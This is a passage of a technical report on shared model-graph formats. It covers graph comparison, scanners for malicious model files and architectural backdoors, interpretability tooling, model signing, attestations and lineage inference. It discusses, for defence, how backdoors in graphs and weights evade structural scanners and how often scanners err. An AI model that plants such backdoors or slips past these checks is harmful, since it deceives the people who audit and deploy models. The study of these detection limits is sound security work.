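An inspector may want to compare an exported model with its published design, or one release with another. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) recommends that developers keep an accurate specification of the intended architecture for such comparisons.

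Comparing the files byte by byte doesn't work, because ONNX doesn't fix the order of initializers, makes node names optional and often allows more than one order of nodes. Two exporters could write the small network with different names, one listing W2 first and the other last.

One solution is to replace each value's name with a description of how the graph computes it. With ReLU in its original place, h3 becomes Relu(Add(MatMul(W1, x), b1)). In the altered network from the start of this report, the corresponding value is Add(Relu(MatMul(W1, x)), b1), so comparing the two exposes the swap that tests on pixel brightnesses missed. These descriptions would become very long in a large model, so a program would hash each one into a short fingerprint. Two graphs whose outputs have the same fingerprint perform the same operations, whatever names and order their files use.

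The inspector can include the weight values in these fingerprints or leave them out. *TAO* (2025) describes a way to verify neural-network calculations that fingerprints the weights and graph structure separately, so an inspector can see whether a new release changed the weights, the graph or both. The method sorts the weight tensors by name before hashing them, so a converter that renames them could change the weight fingerprint even if every value stays the same.

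Different weights can also compute the same function. In the small network, swapping the two hidden values gives W1 = [[2, 0], [1, −1]], b1 = (1, 0) and W2 = (2, 1). The output is still 6 for x = (1, 2) and is unchanged for every other input, but all three tensors have new fingerprints.

### When equivalent graphs have different forms

A standard order can't show that two different calculations always give the same answer. *Unleashing the Power of Equality Saturation for Tensor Program Superoptimization* (2026) gives the example of AB + AC and A(B + C), which are equal for matrices A, B and C, apart from rounding. The first needs two multiplications and an addition, and the second needs one of each.

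Equality saturation, the technique in that paper's title, handles such cases by keeping all the forms it finds. For example, a program starts with AB + AC, applies a rule such as "factor out A", and stores the new form in the same group as the old one. It keeps applying every rule until nothing new appears or it runs out of time or memory. To compare two models, it puts both graphs into one collection and checks whether their outputs end up in the same group.

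*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) applies this idea to models in Transformers and vLLM. The two programs' graphs for GPT-2, an early language model, look quite different. Transformers uses an operator called addmm, whereas vLLM uses one called linear and stores the weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Transformers computes attention in several steps, while vLLM uses a single fused operator whose workings don't appear in the graph.

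Writing a rule by hand for every such difference is impractical, so the tool Emerge searches for rules automatically. It runs both versions on the same input, finds intermediate tensors with matching values and proposes a rule that would explain the match. It can prove some rules with an automatic solver, but it checks fused operators only on random inputs. A result of "equivalent" can therefore rest partly on testing. An inspector who has the files but can't run them can't use the method.

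Emerge found 10 of 13 known bugs and eight new ones, which developers confirmed. When it can't connect two graphs, it reports the first place where they seem to diverge. The divergence may be a bug, or Emerge may have failed to find the right rule. Inspectors can avoid much of this difficulty by asking a developer to export both releases with the same version of the same tool.

### Opening the file safely

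Opening a pickle file can run an attacker's code because the file's instructions for rebuilding Python objects can call functions. A safetensors file holds only data, so reading it doesn't run code from the file. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes the format as preventing code execution by design. This protection doesn't cover Python code that the developer supplies alongside the weights.

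An ONNX file is also data, but a malformed file could still exploit a bug in the software that reads it. According to the project's security assurance case (ONNX, 2026, updated in August), the ONNX Python package aims for memory-safe parsing, so a hostile file shouldn't make the parser read or write memory it shouldn't access. The same aim covers the tools that check a model, work out its tensor shapes or convert it to another version. When a model's tensors are stored in a separate file, the package checks that file's path so that a hostile model can't make it read files outside the model's folder.

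The document also lists what users can't rely on. A file may exhaust the computer's memory or processing time, and users have to guard against this themselves. The project doesn't yet consider its reference implementation safe for production use on untrusted inputs. Automated testing with deliberately malformed files is at an early stage.

Two of the disclaimers affect inspection. Loading a model doesn't run ONNX's checker, so the inspector has to run it separately. The checker is also only best-effort, so a model that passes may still contain nodes that break the specification. The parser accepts and preserves fields it doesn't recognise, so that older software can handle newer files. An inspector's tool may therefore show a graph that looks complete while the file holds extra data that another program could read. A careful inspector would list any unknown fields and ask the developer what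 they are for.

### How often file scanners are wrong

Several free scanners look for dangerous code in model files without running them. Ali and Case tested four of them on a public set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files:

| Scanner | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 2 of 84 | 91 of 252 |
| PickleScan | 5 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelScan | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
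| Fickling | 82 of 84 | 252 of 252 |

ModelScan and PickleScan check the functions a file calls against a list of forbidden ones. *PickleBall* (2025), which introduced this set of files, argues that no such list can be complete. A longer list also flags more harmless files, and ModelScan's 16 false alarms came from forbidding a function that ordinary models often use. *PickleBall* reports no false alarms for ModelScan, possibly because it tested a different version of the scanner. Fickling did badly partly because it couldn't read PyTorch's archive files.

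A scanner may also return no verdict. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tested three scanners on 135 kinds of artificial file, each known to be malicious or harmless. ModelScan returned a verdict on only 67 kinds, though all of those verdicts were correct. ModelAudit returned a verdict on every kind and flagged all 70 malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Lan and colleagues point out that some of the flags on harmless files are useful warnings, because those files contained constructs that could run code.

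Scanner coverage has been a problem on public sites too. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examined 13,466 files on Hugging Face that used unsafe storage methods. The site's scanner had flagged 38% of them and missed the rest mostly because it covered only pickle and pickle-based formats.

False alarms matter more when malicious files are rare. Ali and Case also scanned 145,000 public models with their own tool, which runs each model and monitors its requests to the operating system. They found 41 malicious models, and ModelScan detected about 12 of them (29%). If ModelScan wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless models, as in the table, it would raise about 9,000 false alarms in the same collection. The true number could differ a lot because the test files may not resemble typical uploads, but someone would still have to review many harmless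 models to find a few malicious ones.

### Scanning the structure

Researchers have demonstrated tampering with both the graphs and the weights of models. Structural scanners look for graph tampering, for example by searching for branches or operators that the original design lacks. Childress and colleagues consider this a low-effort first check that finds obvious additions. It can miss logic that is spread across many layers or that a compiler adds after the inspection. People also often miss such changes. In a user study that Childress and colleagues cite, reviewers recognised the suspicious components in only 37% of cases.

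Protect AI's commercial scanner, Guardian, examined 4.47 million model versions in its first six months and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Only some of these issues concern graph structure. Childress and colleagues treat the structural findings as suspicions because no public analysis had shown that anyone could activate the flagged branches.

Developers may dispute such findings. In *security warning on model.onnx*, a user called hugging-joe asked Minish Lab about an "architectural backdoor" warning on one of its models. The developers replied that they believed it was a false positive and linked to their public export code, which they said contained no suspicious branches. The same rule marked an ONNX model from Nvidia as "Suspicious" in July 2026, according to Palo Alto Networks' public scan record *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*. Neither warning is evidence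 of tampering. An inspector can't reliably estimate the error rate of such warnings, because public test collections contain few models with altered structures.

Even a perfect structural scanner would leave most of a model unexamined. Changing the second number in W2 from 2 to −2 would make the small network return −6 instead of 6 for x = (1, 2), but its list of nodes and tensor shapes would stay the same. A language model has billions of such numbers. An inspector with a trusted copy could detect the change by comparing the weights. Without a copy, the inspector would have to work out what the weights do. Childress and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues showing that some malicious changes to weights are computationally indistinguishable from normal training, so even full access to a model may not be enough to find them.

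## Does a common graph help to interpret what a model has learned?

With a common graph, researchers could find and change the values inside a model in the same way, whichever framework its developers used. The graph wouldn't show what those values mean, because that depends on the weights, and two models with identical graphs can have learned different things. The main interpretability tools for open language models work on the models' PyTorch code, which usually keeps more of a model's structure than an exported file does.

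### Reading values, changing them and calculating gradients

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained model gets from its input to its output. For example, a researcher might ask why the small two-layer network outputs 6 for x = (1, 2) but 12 for x = (2, 0). The tensor after ReLU, h3, contains the outputs of the network's two hidden units. It is (0, 3) in the first case and (2, 5) in the second.

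One way to find out is to run the network on (1, 2) but replace the 3 in h3 with the 5 from the other run. The output rises from 6 to 10, so the second hidden unit accounts for 4 of the difference. Replacing the 0 with 2 instead raises the output to 8, so the first unit accounts for the other 2. Researchers call this activation patching. It requires software that can read and overwrite h3 during a run, and an address for h3 that stays the same across runs.

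Patching takes a separate run for each value, which is slow in a large model. Gradients, the derivatives that frameworks use in training, offer a shortcut, because one backward pass through the graph computes them for all the values at once. For x = (1, 2), the gradient for h3 is (1, 2), so raising the second number in h3 by 2 should raise the output by 4, as it did.

Gradients can also miss the effect of a large change. Before ReLU, the first unit's value is −1, and its gradient is 0 because a slightly different value would still be negative. But replacing it with the 2 from the other run raises the output to 8. Researchers therefore often use gradients to choose which values to examine, then check those values by patching.

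The same kind of experiment works on language models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which setting three internal values of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 makes the model invert the meaning of its output, for instance by producing "lie" instead of "truth". Their address consists of a layer (16), the matrix they feed into, and their positions in the tensor (394, 5490 and 8929).

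### Re-implementing models or wrapping them

Most research on open language models uses the code in Hugging Face's Transformers library, where each architecture has its own names for its parts. The two main ways for a tool to deal with this are to re-implement every model with consistent names or to wrap the original code and translate the names.

TransformerLens, a widely used library, took the first approach until April 2026. Researchers could write an experiment once and run it on any supported model, but somebody had to program each new architecture into the library, and any difference from the original model was a potential bug. Larson (2026) announced a switch to wrapping in *TransformerLens 3.0*. A short adapter for each architecture now maps the original model's parts to a standard set, such as embedding, attention and normalisation. Version 2.0 launched with support for about two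 dozen model families, and version 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. The project hasn't checked all of these models, and TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* lists each one's verification status.

NNsight, the library that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, has always wrapped the original code. It works with any PyTorch network but keeps each model's own names. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, adds standard names on top of NNsight, covering more than 50 model variants. The same value, the output of layer 5, therefore has at least four addresses:

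| Software | Address of the output of layer 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 in Transformers | transformer.h[5].output |
| Llama in Transformers | model.layers[5].output |
| nnterp | layers_output[5] |
| TransformerLens 3.0 | blocks.5.hook_out |

The first two rows use NNsight's notation. The notations in the last two rows are both meant as standards, but a researcher who moves from one library to the other has to rewrite the addresses.

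### How closely the tools match the original model

Older versions of TransformerLens also changed the weights when they loaded a model. For example, if a model multiplied a value by 3 and then by a weight of 2, the library could store a weight of 6 and skip the first step. This simplifies some analyses and gives the same final probabilities in exact arithmetic, but on a computer they may differ because of rounding.

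Small rounding differences matter more in a mixture-of-experts model because they can change which few of its many sub-networks process a token. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in tests on one such model, Mixtral, in 16-bit precision, the errors in the raw output scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002. It suggests leaving the weights unprocessed or using more precise numbers.

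TransformerLens 3.0 keeps a model's original weights by default, so its internal values match those in the Transformers library. Older versions processed the weights by default and gave different values. The old addresses still work, so a researcher who repeats an old experiment can get a different number from the same address. The migration guide explains how to switch the old processing back on.

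Re-implemented models also took longer to load. In 2024 tests with Llama 3.1 8B, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that loading took 20.6 seconds in TransformerLens and 6.0 seconds in NNsight. TransformerLens was probably slower because it had to convert the weights. After loading, activation patching took about a third of a second in both.

A wrapper matches the original model better but can break when someone updates the original code. Since version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Llama and Qwen models have returned a single tensor instead of a tuple that began with that tensor. A script that still takes the first item would now get only the values for the first text in the batch, without an error message. Dumas reports that this change caused silent bugs in many experiments.

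nnterp caught the change on the day it happened, because it tests each model as it loads. It checks the shapes of the values, for example, and whether changing one affects the output. Dumas describes these as sanity checks that could miss subtle bugs.

Wrappers also can't read a value that the original code never stores. In attention, each token gives every earlier token a share of its attention, and the shares add up to 1. Researchers often want to see these shares, but fast versions of attention fuse the steps and don't keep them. To read them, nnterp has to switch the model to a slower version of attention, which Transformers calls "eager". TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* shows an adapter that does the same for the Apertus models. Four of the 26 model classes that Dumas lists as working with nnterp didn't yet have full support for reading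 attention shares.

Companies usually serve language models with faster programs than the Transformers library, such as vLLM. *vLLM-Lens*, which describes an interpretability tool for vLLM, reports that the tool ran about 20% slower than vLLM alone. The developers ran this benchmark themselves, on the computer cluster for which they had optimised the tool. If the result holds elsewhere, researchers could study a large model in a program much like the one its users rely on, with only a modest loss of speed.

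### Storing an experiment as a graph

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also created a common representation for experiments, which they call an intervention graph. It consists of ordinary tensor operations plus two kinds of connection to the model. A getter copies a value out of the model, and a setter puts a value back in. For the patching experiment on the small network, it would look roughly like this:

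```
get   h3                                   -> a
      replace the second number of a by 5  -> b
set   h3 to b
save  y
```

An experiment can't use a value to change something the model calculated earlier. It could use h1 to change h3, for example, but not the reverse. This rule keeps the combined graph free of loops.

NNsight can save an intervention graph as a text file and send it to NDIF, a service that keeps large models loaded on shared computers. NDIF runs the experiment and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. Remote runs were faster than local ones for models with 3 billion weights or more, because the researcher didn't have to load the model first.

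Limited access to large models has been an obstacle to interpretability research. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would score 25%.

Anthropic's earlier internal system, Garcon, let researchers run any code on a model. This made it unsafe for several people to share one copy, so each needed their own. An intervention graph limits users to known operations, and NDIF's users can't access the stored weights directly. A company could therefore run outsiders' experiments without handing over its model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider this technically feasible and encourage companies to offer it, but NDIF covers only open models.

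### What a common graph would add

NNsight's experiments connect to a model through its PyTorch code, so they don't work on a JAX model, for which researchers need a separate tool such as Penzai. In an ONNX file, each tensor that passes between nodes has a name, whichever framework the model came from. A program can use these names to read and change values by editing the graph:

```
input:   change  float32 [2]
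node:    Relu   (h2)          -> h3
         Add    (h3, change)  -> h3_new
         MatMul (W2, h3_new)  -> y
output:  y, h3
```

If the change is (0, 0), the network behaves as before. For x = (1, 2), a change of (0, 2) repeats the earlier patching experiment and gives 10. The same program could edit a graph from any framework, and any runtime that supports ONNX could run the result.

But ONNX doesn't standardise the names, and Roy and colleagues point out that they may change when a developer exports a model again. They designed VNN-LIB 2.0 so that queries about a model's inputs and outputs would keep working after a re-export. References to hidden values use the names in the file, so an inspector may have to update those references.

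A tensor's name in an ONNX graph doesn't identify its role in the model. For each token, attention calculates three sets of numbers, called queries, keys and values. Many models use three matrix multiplications for this, while GPT-2 uses one and then splits the result. A researcher looking for the queries would have to find a whole tensor in one ONNX graph and part of a tensor in another. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* describes a standard address for the queries that works in both cases, because the library's developers wrote an adapter to handle the difference. A common format would still need adapters like this, although one adapter could serve several frameworks.

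Some roles don't exist in every architecture. Mamba models process text without ordinary attention, so an address for attention shares refers to nothing in them. TransformerLens has experimental support for Mamba, but doesn't cover these models in its main verification tests, which are designed for models built like transformers. For Mamba-2, TransformerLens can calculate an equivalent table of attention shares, which lets researchers compare Mamba-2 with transformers.

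### What export removes

Exporting a model can discard much of the information an interpretability tool relies on. In PyTorch, a model is a hierarchy of named parts, so a researcher can select the attention part of layer 5 by name. An exported graph may be one long list of operations, with nothing to mark where layer 5 begins. Exporters can keep the original names in the metadata, but ONNX doesn't require them to.

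Fusion also removes addresses, such as those of h1 and h2 in the earlier example. Attention shares lose their addresses when an exporter writes attention as a single operator. Runtimes fuse operators too, so a value that appears in the file may not exist during execution.

Gradients are often missing as well, because software for running finished models normally runs only the forward calculation. A tool could build the backward calculation from the graph, but it would need a derivative rule for every operator, and it wouldn't have one for a custom operator such as Gate. JAX can store the backward calculation when it saves an exported function, but only if the developer asks for it. In a quantized model, rounding turns a smooth function into flat steps, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere.

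An inspector who wants to interpret a model should ask for a full-precision export made before any fusion, with the original layer names in the metadata. The PyTorch code and weights are usually even more useful, if the developer is willing to share them.

### Two models with one graph

If a developer trained the Llama 3.1 8B design again from different random starting weights, the new model would have the same graph, so positions 394, 5490 and 8929 in layer 16 would still exist. But setting them to 10 would probably not turn "truth" into "lie", because there is no reason to expect training to put the same concept in the same positions again.

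Two models can differ in this way even if they compute the same function. For example, swapping the small network's hidden units along with their weights, as in the earlier comparison of graphs, changes h3 from (0, 3) to (3, 0) for x = (1, 2) but leaves the output at 6.

A researcher who had found that the second number in h3 produces the whole output would see a 0 in that position in the swapped network. The graph and the output haven't changed, so the researcher couldn't tell from either that the finding now applies to the first number. A layer with 16,384 hidden units, like the one in the earlier calculation of model size, has 16,384! such orderings, a number with almost 62,000 digits.

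The size of a value can be arbitrary too. If someone doubles the second unit's weights in W1 and b1 and halves its weight in W2, its value in h3 becomes 6 instead of 3, and the output is still 6.

Large models often spread a concept across many units, so researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many values at one address. A direction is a list of numbers that only makes sense for a particular set of model weights, so anyone who publishes one has to specify exactly which weights and which address it belongs to.

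Addresses carry over best between a model and a version trained further from the same weights. Further training often changes the weights only a little, so most units are likely to keep their roles, and an inspector can compare the two models address by address. The inspector still has to check that a unit or direction has the same effect in both models.

### Graphs of what influenced one answer

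A computational graph covers every input a model can accept. Some researchers also draw graphs of what influenced one particular output. For x = (1, 2), the small network outputs 6, all of it through the second hidden unit, with 4 from the first input and 2 from b1. The first hidden unit contributes nothing, so this graph could leave it out. For x = (2, 0), the first hidden unit contributes 2 and the second contributes 10, so the graph would include both.

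Attribution graphs are used to interpret language models, and Anthropic's researchers published the best-known version in 2025. Individual units in a language model are often hard to interpret, so the method first trains a substitute for the model's feed-forward parts. The substitute has many more units, called features, but only a few are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, the method holds the attention shares fixed, calculates how strongly each active feature affects later ones, and removes the weakest connections.

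One prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with another state's changed the answer to that state's capital, which supports the explanation. But the researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute also doesn't reproduce the model exactly, so the graphs include "error" nodes for what it fails to explain.

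*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph from the model's own units. For each input, the system records which units are active, their values and the weights that connect them. The paper calls the result an inference provenance graph, where "provenance" means the history of one calculation, not of the model.

DeepProv compares many of these graphs, for example those of ordinary images with those of images that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. A second neural network learns to tell the two groups apart, which it did with 99% accuracy. An explanation method then identifies the units that mattered most to its decision. To repair the classifier without changing its weights, DeepProv switches off units that are active only under attack and moves the values of other selected units towards their usual level on ordinary inputs.

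The table gives the classifiers' accuracy for four combinations of model and attack. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 of small colour photographs.

| Classifier and attack | Under attack, before repair | Under attack, after repair | Ordinary images, before | Ordinary images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 5.9% | 73.1% | 97.7% | 97.1% |
| MNIST, APGD-DLR | 40.6% | 62.8% | 97.7% | 97.5% |
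| CIFAR-10 (ResNet18), PGD | 3.1% | 63.3% | 87.9% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet18), SPSA | 24.1% | 44.2% | 87.9% | 86.0% |

Repairs for one attack didn't always help against another. On MNIST, the repairs for FGSM raised accuracy under PGD from 3.5% to 73.8%, but those for APGD-DLR raised accuracy under FGSM only from 5.9% to 9.2%. On ResNet18, the researchers had to add a detector so that the repairs applied only to suspicious images. Ben Hmida and colleagues tested DeepProv on small image and malware classifiers, so it's unclear how well it would work on a language model with billions of weights.

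Tools for the two kinds of graph don't seem to share a format. The open-source program circuit-tracer, released in 2025, saves attribution graphs as files that its users can exchange and display on the website Neuronpedia. The nodes in those files are features of a particular substitute model, whereas the nodes in DeepProv's graphs are units of the original model.

A shared format would need to record which weights and input produced each graph, and how the tool measured influence. Readers would need to know the method to interpret the number on an edge, because different methods can give different results. For the first hidden unit before ReLU, the gradient was 0, while patching changed the output by 2.

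## Can a common format show where a model came from?

A common format can hold notes about a model's origin, but anyone who can edit the file can also edit the notes. Evidence from outside the graph is stronger. A digital signature can show that a file is unaltered, signed records of each conversion can show how the file was produced, and comparing the model's weights with those of other models can often show which earlier model it descends from. None of these can establish what data the developer trained the model on.

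### Is the file unaltered?

The file fingerprints mentioned earlier are cryptographic hashes. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, whatever the size of the file. Changing a single weight in a 15-gigabyte model gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as the first. ONNX's optional digest for separate weight files uses an older function, SHA-1. Since 2017, researchers have been able to create pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so the digest offers little protection against a dishonest publisher who prepares two sets of weights in advance.

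The correct hash has to come from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who can replace a model on a website can usually replace the hash posted beside it. Digital signatures help because the publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

Most models consist of several files, such as weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer. OpenSSF Model Signing, a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers them all with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025) that the signing program lists every file with its hash and then signs the list. Each entry also gives the file's path, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. Changing only the configuration file therefore breaks the signature. The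 signature doesn't cover model code in a separate program such as llama.cpp.

Publishers can sign a model with a company certificate, their own key, or Sigstore, a free service that lets them log in with an existing account instead of guarding a private key for years. Anyone checking a Sigstore signature specifies which account and login provider they expect, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows.

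Model signing works with any file format, so it doesn't need a common graph. It also proves little about origin, because someone who copies another company's model can sign the copy under their own name.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the signing software in April 2025. The specification followed in June, when its developers called it ready for adoption. The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, still listed the software as alpha. Google (2025) planned to build signing into frameworks and the upload process of model-sharing sites, and later to extend it to datasets.

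### From checkpoint to quantized file

A signature on the final file doesn't show how anyone made it. Each conversion changes the bytes, and therefore the hash, so each needs its own attestation. Suppose a developer exports a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights from training) to ONNX and then quantizes it to 8 bits. The two attestations might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

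```
attestation 1: export
  input    checkpoint.safetensors    4c1e...
  tool     PyTorch ONNX exporter     version; operator set 21; input sizes
  output   model.onnx                9a07...

attestation 2: quantization
  input    model.onnx                9a07...
           calibration samples       d35b...
  tool     ONNX Runtime quantizer    version; 8-bit; static
  output   model-int8.onnx           77f2...
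```

The developer signs both attestations. An auditor who finds the file 77f2 on a device looks for the attestation that lists it as the output, reads the input, 9a07, and repeats the search with each input until reaching the checkpoint. If someone had fine-tuned the model between the two steps, the hash of the quantizer's input wouldn't match the output hash in the first attestation.

If the first attestation is missing, the auditor can still trace the quantized file to 9a07, but nothing connects 9a07 to the checkpoint or to any safety tests the developer ran on it. The auditor can try to establish that connection by exporting the checkpoint again. If the new file's hash is 9a07, the auditor has confirmed the connection without relying on the developer's claim.

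Two versions of an exporter can write the same graph as different files, so a different hash doesn't prove that the developer lied. ONNX has fields for the exporter's name and version, which can help the auditor choose the right version, but it has no standard field for the exporter's settings. If the hashes differ, the auditor can compare the two graphs and their weights instead. A common format makes this easier because one comparison tool can serve models from many frameworks.

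The quantization step is harder to repeat, because the result depends on the calibration samples, and the developer may be unable to share them if they came from customers. An auditor can still run a weaker test, which is to check that each stored weight is within half a quantization step of the original. Suppose a 4-bit file stores the small network's W1 in multiples of 0.3, so that 1, −1, 2 and 0 become 0.9, −0.9, 2.1 and 0. Every stored number is within 0.15 of the original, so the file is consistent with the checkpoint. But an original weight of 0.8 or 1.04 would also have become 0.9, so a lightly fine-tuned checkpoint could have produced the same file.

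The auditor also has to put two models' weights in the same order before comparing them position by position. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report on a tool for tracing models' ancestry, notes that the converter from Hugging Face's files to GGUF reorders the rows of two kinds of attention matrix in Llama-family models.

Auditors usually can't check a training record by repeating the training. This is too expensive for most of them, and small rounding differences between runs can produce different weights. An attestation of training is therefore only as reliable as whoever signed it. Some research systems generate the record automatically during training. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) mentions one, AIBoMGen, which records hashes, datasets and details of the computing environment and signs the result. This makes careless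 records and ones invented later less likely, but it doesn't by itself prove what the computer executed.

Sharif proposes extending the chain from the training data to a model's individual answers, with each attestation referring to the one before. The proposal isn't a standard. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force.

### Keeping the weights under lock

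A chain of attestations covers only the steps that people choose to record. A customer who has the weights can fine-tune or copy them without telling anyone. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard meant to give developers some control over what customers do with the weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works.

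The developer encrypts the weights and signs a list of conditions for decrypting them. Before a customer's computer loads the model, a program called a key broker sends it a single-use challenge. The computer's processor (and its GPU, if the developer requires it) returns signed evidence that covers the challenge and a measurement of the running software. The broker releases the decryption key only if the evidence is valid, recent and consistent with the conditions. The developer can withdraw access later.

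OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the customer's software in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic hardware evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU, so passing them confirms that the program's logic works but provides no evidence about any real machine.

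The broker also can't tell a genuine hardware signature from one that an attacker made with a key extracted from a chip, and researchers have demonstrated physical attacks of this kind. Even if the system works as intended, it controls where people can use a file and doesn't show how the developer made it. An outside inspector would need a machine that meets the developer's conditions to open the weights.

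### Recording every operation

The attestations above treat each step as a single event. A much more detailed approach is to record every addition and multiplication. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (Abramyan, Ala'anzy and Saeed, 2026) presents a Java system that does this. A programmer wraps each number in an object that records every operation on it. The system saves the operations and all their values as a graph. An auditor can replay the graph later without the original program, but needs CompProv and any custom number types the programmer added.

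Abramyan and colleagues tried CompProv on the value of a cryptocurrency portfolio, the calibration of a metal measuring block and the scoring of river-flow simulations. The replays reproduced every result exactly, but an exact replay can still use inputs that nobody measured. For the measuring block, the original publication left out seven of the 13 inputs, so the researchers had to assume or work out the missing values. They chose one of them to make the answer match the published length. They labelled that value in CompProv as chosen to fit, so readers can see that the match isn't independent confirmation.

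Keeping the records slows a program down and takes up storage. In a test that estimates π from random points, the median slowdown was 10.44 times. Folding, which stores one full pass through a loop and then only the inputs and outputs of later passes, reduced this to 5.84 times. In a second test with heavier arithmetic, the slowdown was 2.13 times, and the folded record took up about 550 megabytes after 250,000 passes.

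Without folding, the π test stored about 6.35 kilobytes for each pass of five operations, or 1.27 kilobytes per operation. The 6.4-billion-weight model in the earlier example performs about 12.9 billion operations per token, so recording every operation at the same rate would take more than 16 terabytes per token. Abramyan and colleagues tested only small, deterministic calculations, none involving a neural network. For neural networks, it would be more practical to record whole tensor operations, since one MatMul node can represent millions of multiplications.

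### What AI bills of materials contain

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a model. It extends the lists of components that many software companies keep for their programs. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began with ordinary software and have added fields for AI. A CycloneDX file can record a model's name, version, supplier, licence, datasets, training settings and known limitations, and can link to papers and source code.

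ONNX's free-form metadata can hold the same information, but one developer might call an entry "parent" and another "base_model", so a program couldn't reliably compare them. CycloneDX has a defined field for each kind of information. In either format, the entries can be false, and anyone with a copy of an unsigned file can change them. Sharif points out that CycloneDX and SPDX document lineage without verifying it cryptographically. A signature would reveal later edits but wouldn't show whether the original entries were true.

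Notes inside an ONNX file stay with the model, but correcting one changes the file's hash, so existing attestations no longer match. If the notes are in a bill of materials outside the file, the publisher can correct them without changing the model. The bill and the model can easily become separated, however, so the bill should include the model's hash.

Erfan and colleagues measured how much of this information is publicly available. They used a tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, to generate CycloneDX files from the public pages of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The results therefore don't show how many developers publish bills of materials themselves. The table gives the share of generated files that contained each kind of information.

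| Information | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and the lowest was 46.6. These scores probably overstate how well the models are documented, because every file got full marks for the required fields, which mostly describe the bill of materials itself. But some of the zeros may be due to the tool, since Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction method may influence which fields appear.

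Even a completed dataset field may not help an auditor much. An entry such as "Wikipedia" doesn't specify which version the developer used or how they filtered it.

### Inferring a model's parent from its weights

Hugging Face has a field where developers can name the model they started from, known as the parent, but the field is optional and the site doesn't verify it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite research by Horwitz and colleagues showing that over 60% of models on the site document no parent. Auditors often need to know the parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives the example of a company that pays a supplier to fine-tune a particular model and wants to check that the supplier used it. Parents can also pass on weaknesses. The same paper cites evidence that adversarial prompts developed against a model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than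 prompts developed against unrelated models.

Lineage inference is possible because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. One common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 for long, unrelated lists. The weights in W1 are (1, −1, 2, 0). If fine-tuning changes them to (1.1, −0.9, 2, 0.1), the similarity is:

```
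1·1.1 + (−1)·(−0.9) + 2·2 + 0·0.1  =  6.0
length of the first list           =  √6.00 ≈ 2.449
length of the second list          =  √6.03 ≈ 2.456
similarity  =  6.0 / (2.449 × 2.456)  ≈  0.998
```

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, combines this measure with three others: how widely the weights vary in each layer, the values of certain small vectors, and the singular values of some matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a roughly 15-gigabyte model, always from the same positions, and compares the result with records of 37 well-known base models. A scan takes about two minutes and doesn't require running the model.

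The method works across safetensors and GGUF because it translates each format's tensor names into standard roles, such as "attention query in layer 5". It also converts quantized weights back to ordinary floating-point numbers and undoes the GGUF converter's reordering of weights. A 4-bit GGUF copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the 16-bit original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. An ONNX reader would need similar translation rules, for the same reason that interpretability tools need adapters.

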